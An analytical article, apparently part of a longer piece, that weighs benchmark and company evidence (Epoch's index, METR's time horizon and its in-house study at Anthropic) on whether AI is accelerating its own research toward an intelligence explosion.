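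The objection is much weaker against an intelligence explosion. An AI that is good at improving AI could start one even if it is bad at other tasks, such as planning weddings. Improving AI consists largely of coding and mathematics, the two things Seth says AI does very well.

But AI is uneven within AI research too. Epoch AI has divided the work of researchers and engineers at leading companies into 62 tasks and rated AI's typical share of each. Globaia, which turns research data into charts, shows that AI already leads in writing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People still decide what to work on, how to divide computing power and what to release. If those decisions matter more than coding speed, better coding will help only up to a point. The only way to find out how much they matter is to measure whether progress has sped up.

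### How fast AI is improving

Until this autumn, the best evidence was that AI had been improving quickly but at a steady pace. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The points have no meaning on their own, but Cunningham and colleagues used the index to judge the feedback loops, and by their conversion 14 points are worth about three doublings of efficiency. A straight line on the index therefore already means exponential growth in efficiency, and an intelligence explosion would make the line bend upwards.

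The trend may have begun to steepen in November. Globaia gives the newest leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 174. GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150, came out in August 2025, so the top score has risen by 24 points in about fifteen months, or about 19 points a year. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, it would have reached 167 or 168. The new model is therefore about half a year ahead of the trend, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. A single model is also weak evidence, because Epoch's 90 percent range for recent leaders extends about three points either side of the estimate, and old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new models.

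AI progress could speed up without AI improving itself. Epoch AI finds that progress on the same index already sped up by about 90 percent in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and with more reinforcement learning. People developed those methods when AI could do little research of its own.

The other well-known measure, METR's time horizon, has stopped working. It is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate, here 50%. The horizon rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, and has doubled every 129 days since 2023. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the trend has continued, the horizon is now about 60 hours, almost four times that limit. These tests could not show whether AI has pulled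 ahead of the trend or fallen behind it since April.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Latest pace | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model from any company | 14 points a year | About 19 points a year since August 2025 | One new model accounts for most of the difference |
| Anthropic's version of the index, its own models only | 15 points a year | 29 points a year since October 2025 | Outsiders can't see most of the evidence |
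| METR's time horizon | Doubled every 129 days | Unknown | The tasks are too short |

### How much AI research AI does

The second row of the table comes from the most direct attempt so far to find out whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic had already published its own figures. It divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did, on a scale from 0 for no AI to 5 for full automation. In March 2026 Claude "led" 1 percent of the work, meaning it took a general request and did most of the task before a person approved the result. In August it led 26 percent, and no part of the work was fully automated.

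Claude itself helped produce these ratings, which is a reason to doubt them. Anthropic compared them with its staff's judgements, and the two matched exactly 59 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35 percent of the time, so Claude's ratings were at least no more erratic than theirs.

The share of work that Claude leads has to level off eventually, like smartphone ownership, and the easiest tasks probably came first. There is therefore no good reason to expect the share to keep rising by about 5 percentage points a month, the rate at which Claude would lead all the work by about November 2027. The share also doesn't measure speed, as the compiler example shows.

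Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace. METR then worked inside the company from August to October, with access to internal data, interviews and the test scores of unreleased models. In its report of 5 November, which Globaia summarises, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. The test scores alone give a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate is higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

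METR guesses that about 80 percent of the speed-up in October was due to AI. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI helped mostly by assisting researchers. It could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

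These findings deserve more weight than another declaration from a chief executive, because METR does not sell AI models and had criticized Anthropic's earlier evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crude. METR also objected that the report did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it, which METR now believes has happened.

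The evidence is still weaker than it looks from the numbers. It comes from one company, and Anthropic blacked out most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The scores come from well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. When METR added other companies' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, about the same as the recent speed-up on Epoch's index (from 14 points a year to 19). According to METR, 1.4 is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, since part of its speed-up was then only catching up, but it is too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests.

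### One jump or a feedback loop

Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion requires AI to compress years of progress into months. A doubling of pace does not yet meet it, because a year's progress still takes six months. It is unclear whether the pace will keep rising.

In a *Scheme* article that Globaia cites, Ben Norman and two co-authors point out that METR's scores fit a one-off jump as well as they fit a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Both would produce a doubling at some point, so the doubling is about equally likely under either explanation. If the jump came from a single large training run and the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect superintelligence in about 2030 rather than 2027.

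On 10 November, the AI Futures Project's six forecasters put METR's finding into their own model and calculated that AI alone is now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. All six expect an AI in 2027 that can do all the coding at an AI company and choose research directions as well as the company's best people. They call the analysis highly preliminary, but think that if they are right, AI companies urgently need to pause or slow down a great deal.

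Their change of mind also bears on whether prediction is failing. In August even the group's most bullish member gave a pace this fast less than a 4 percent chance, but three months later it was their best estimate. A shrinking prediction horizon would produce errors this large over so short a time. But the forecasters made the familiar mistake of expecting too little, and METR's estimate may itself be wrong.

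Progress in 2027 should show which of the two readings is right. If the pace stays at double the old rate, the year will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, or about 30 points on Anthropic's version of the index. If AI progress is speeding itself up, the AI Futures model predicts four to five years' worth, or 60 to 75 points. That difference is far larger than the errors in the scores, provided that the tests don't become too easy to measure it. METR found no clear shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it changed its mind several times while investigating and may have missed something. Deliberate pauses could also slow progress, in which case a slow 2027 would not be evidence against the feedback loop.

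The iPhone showed none of the signs of a singularity that people now look for. Rival engineers could take one apart and explain how it worked, and having one did not make its owner better than everyone else at everything.
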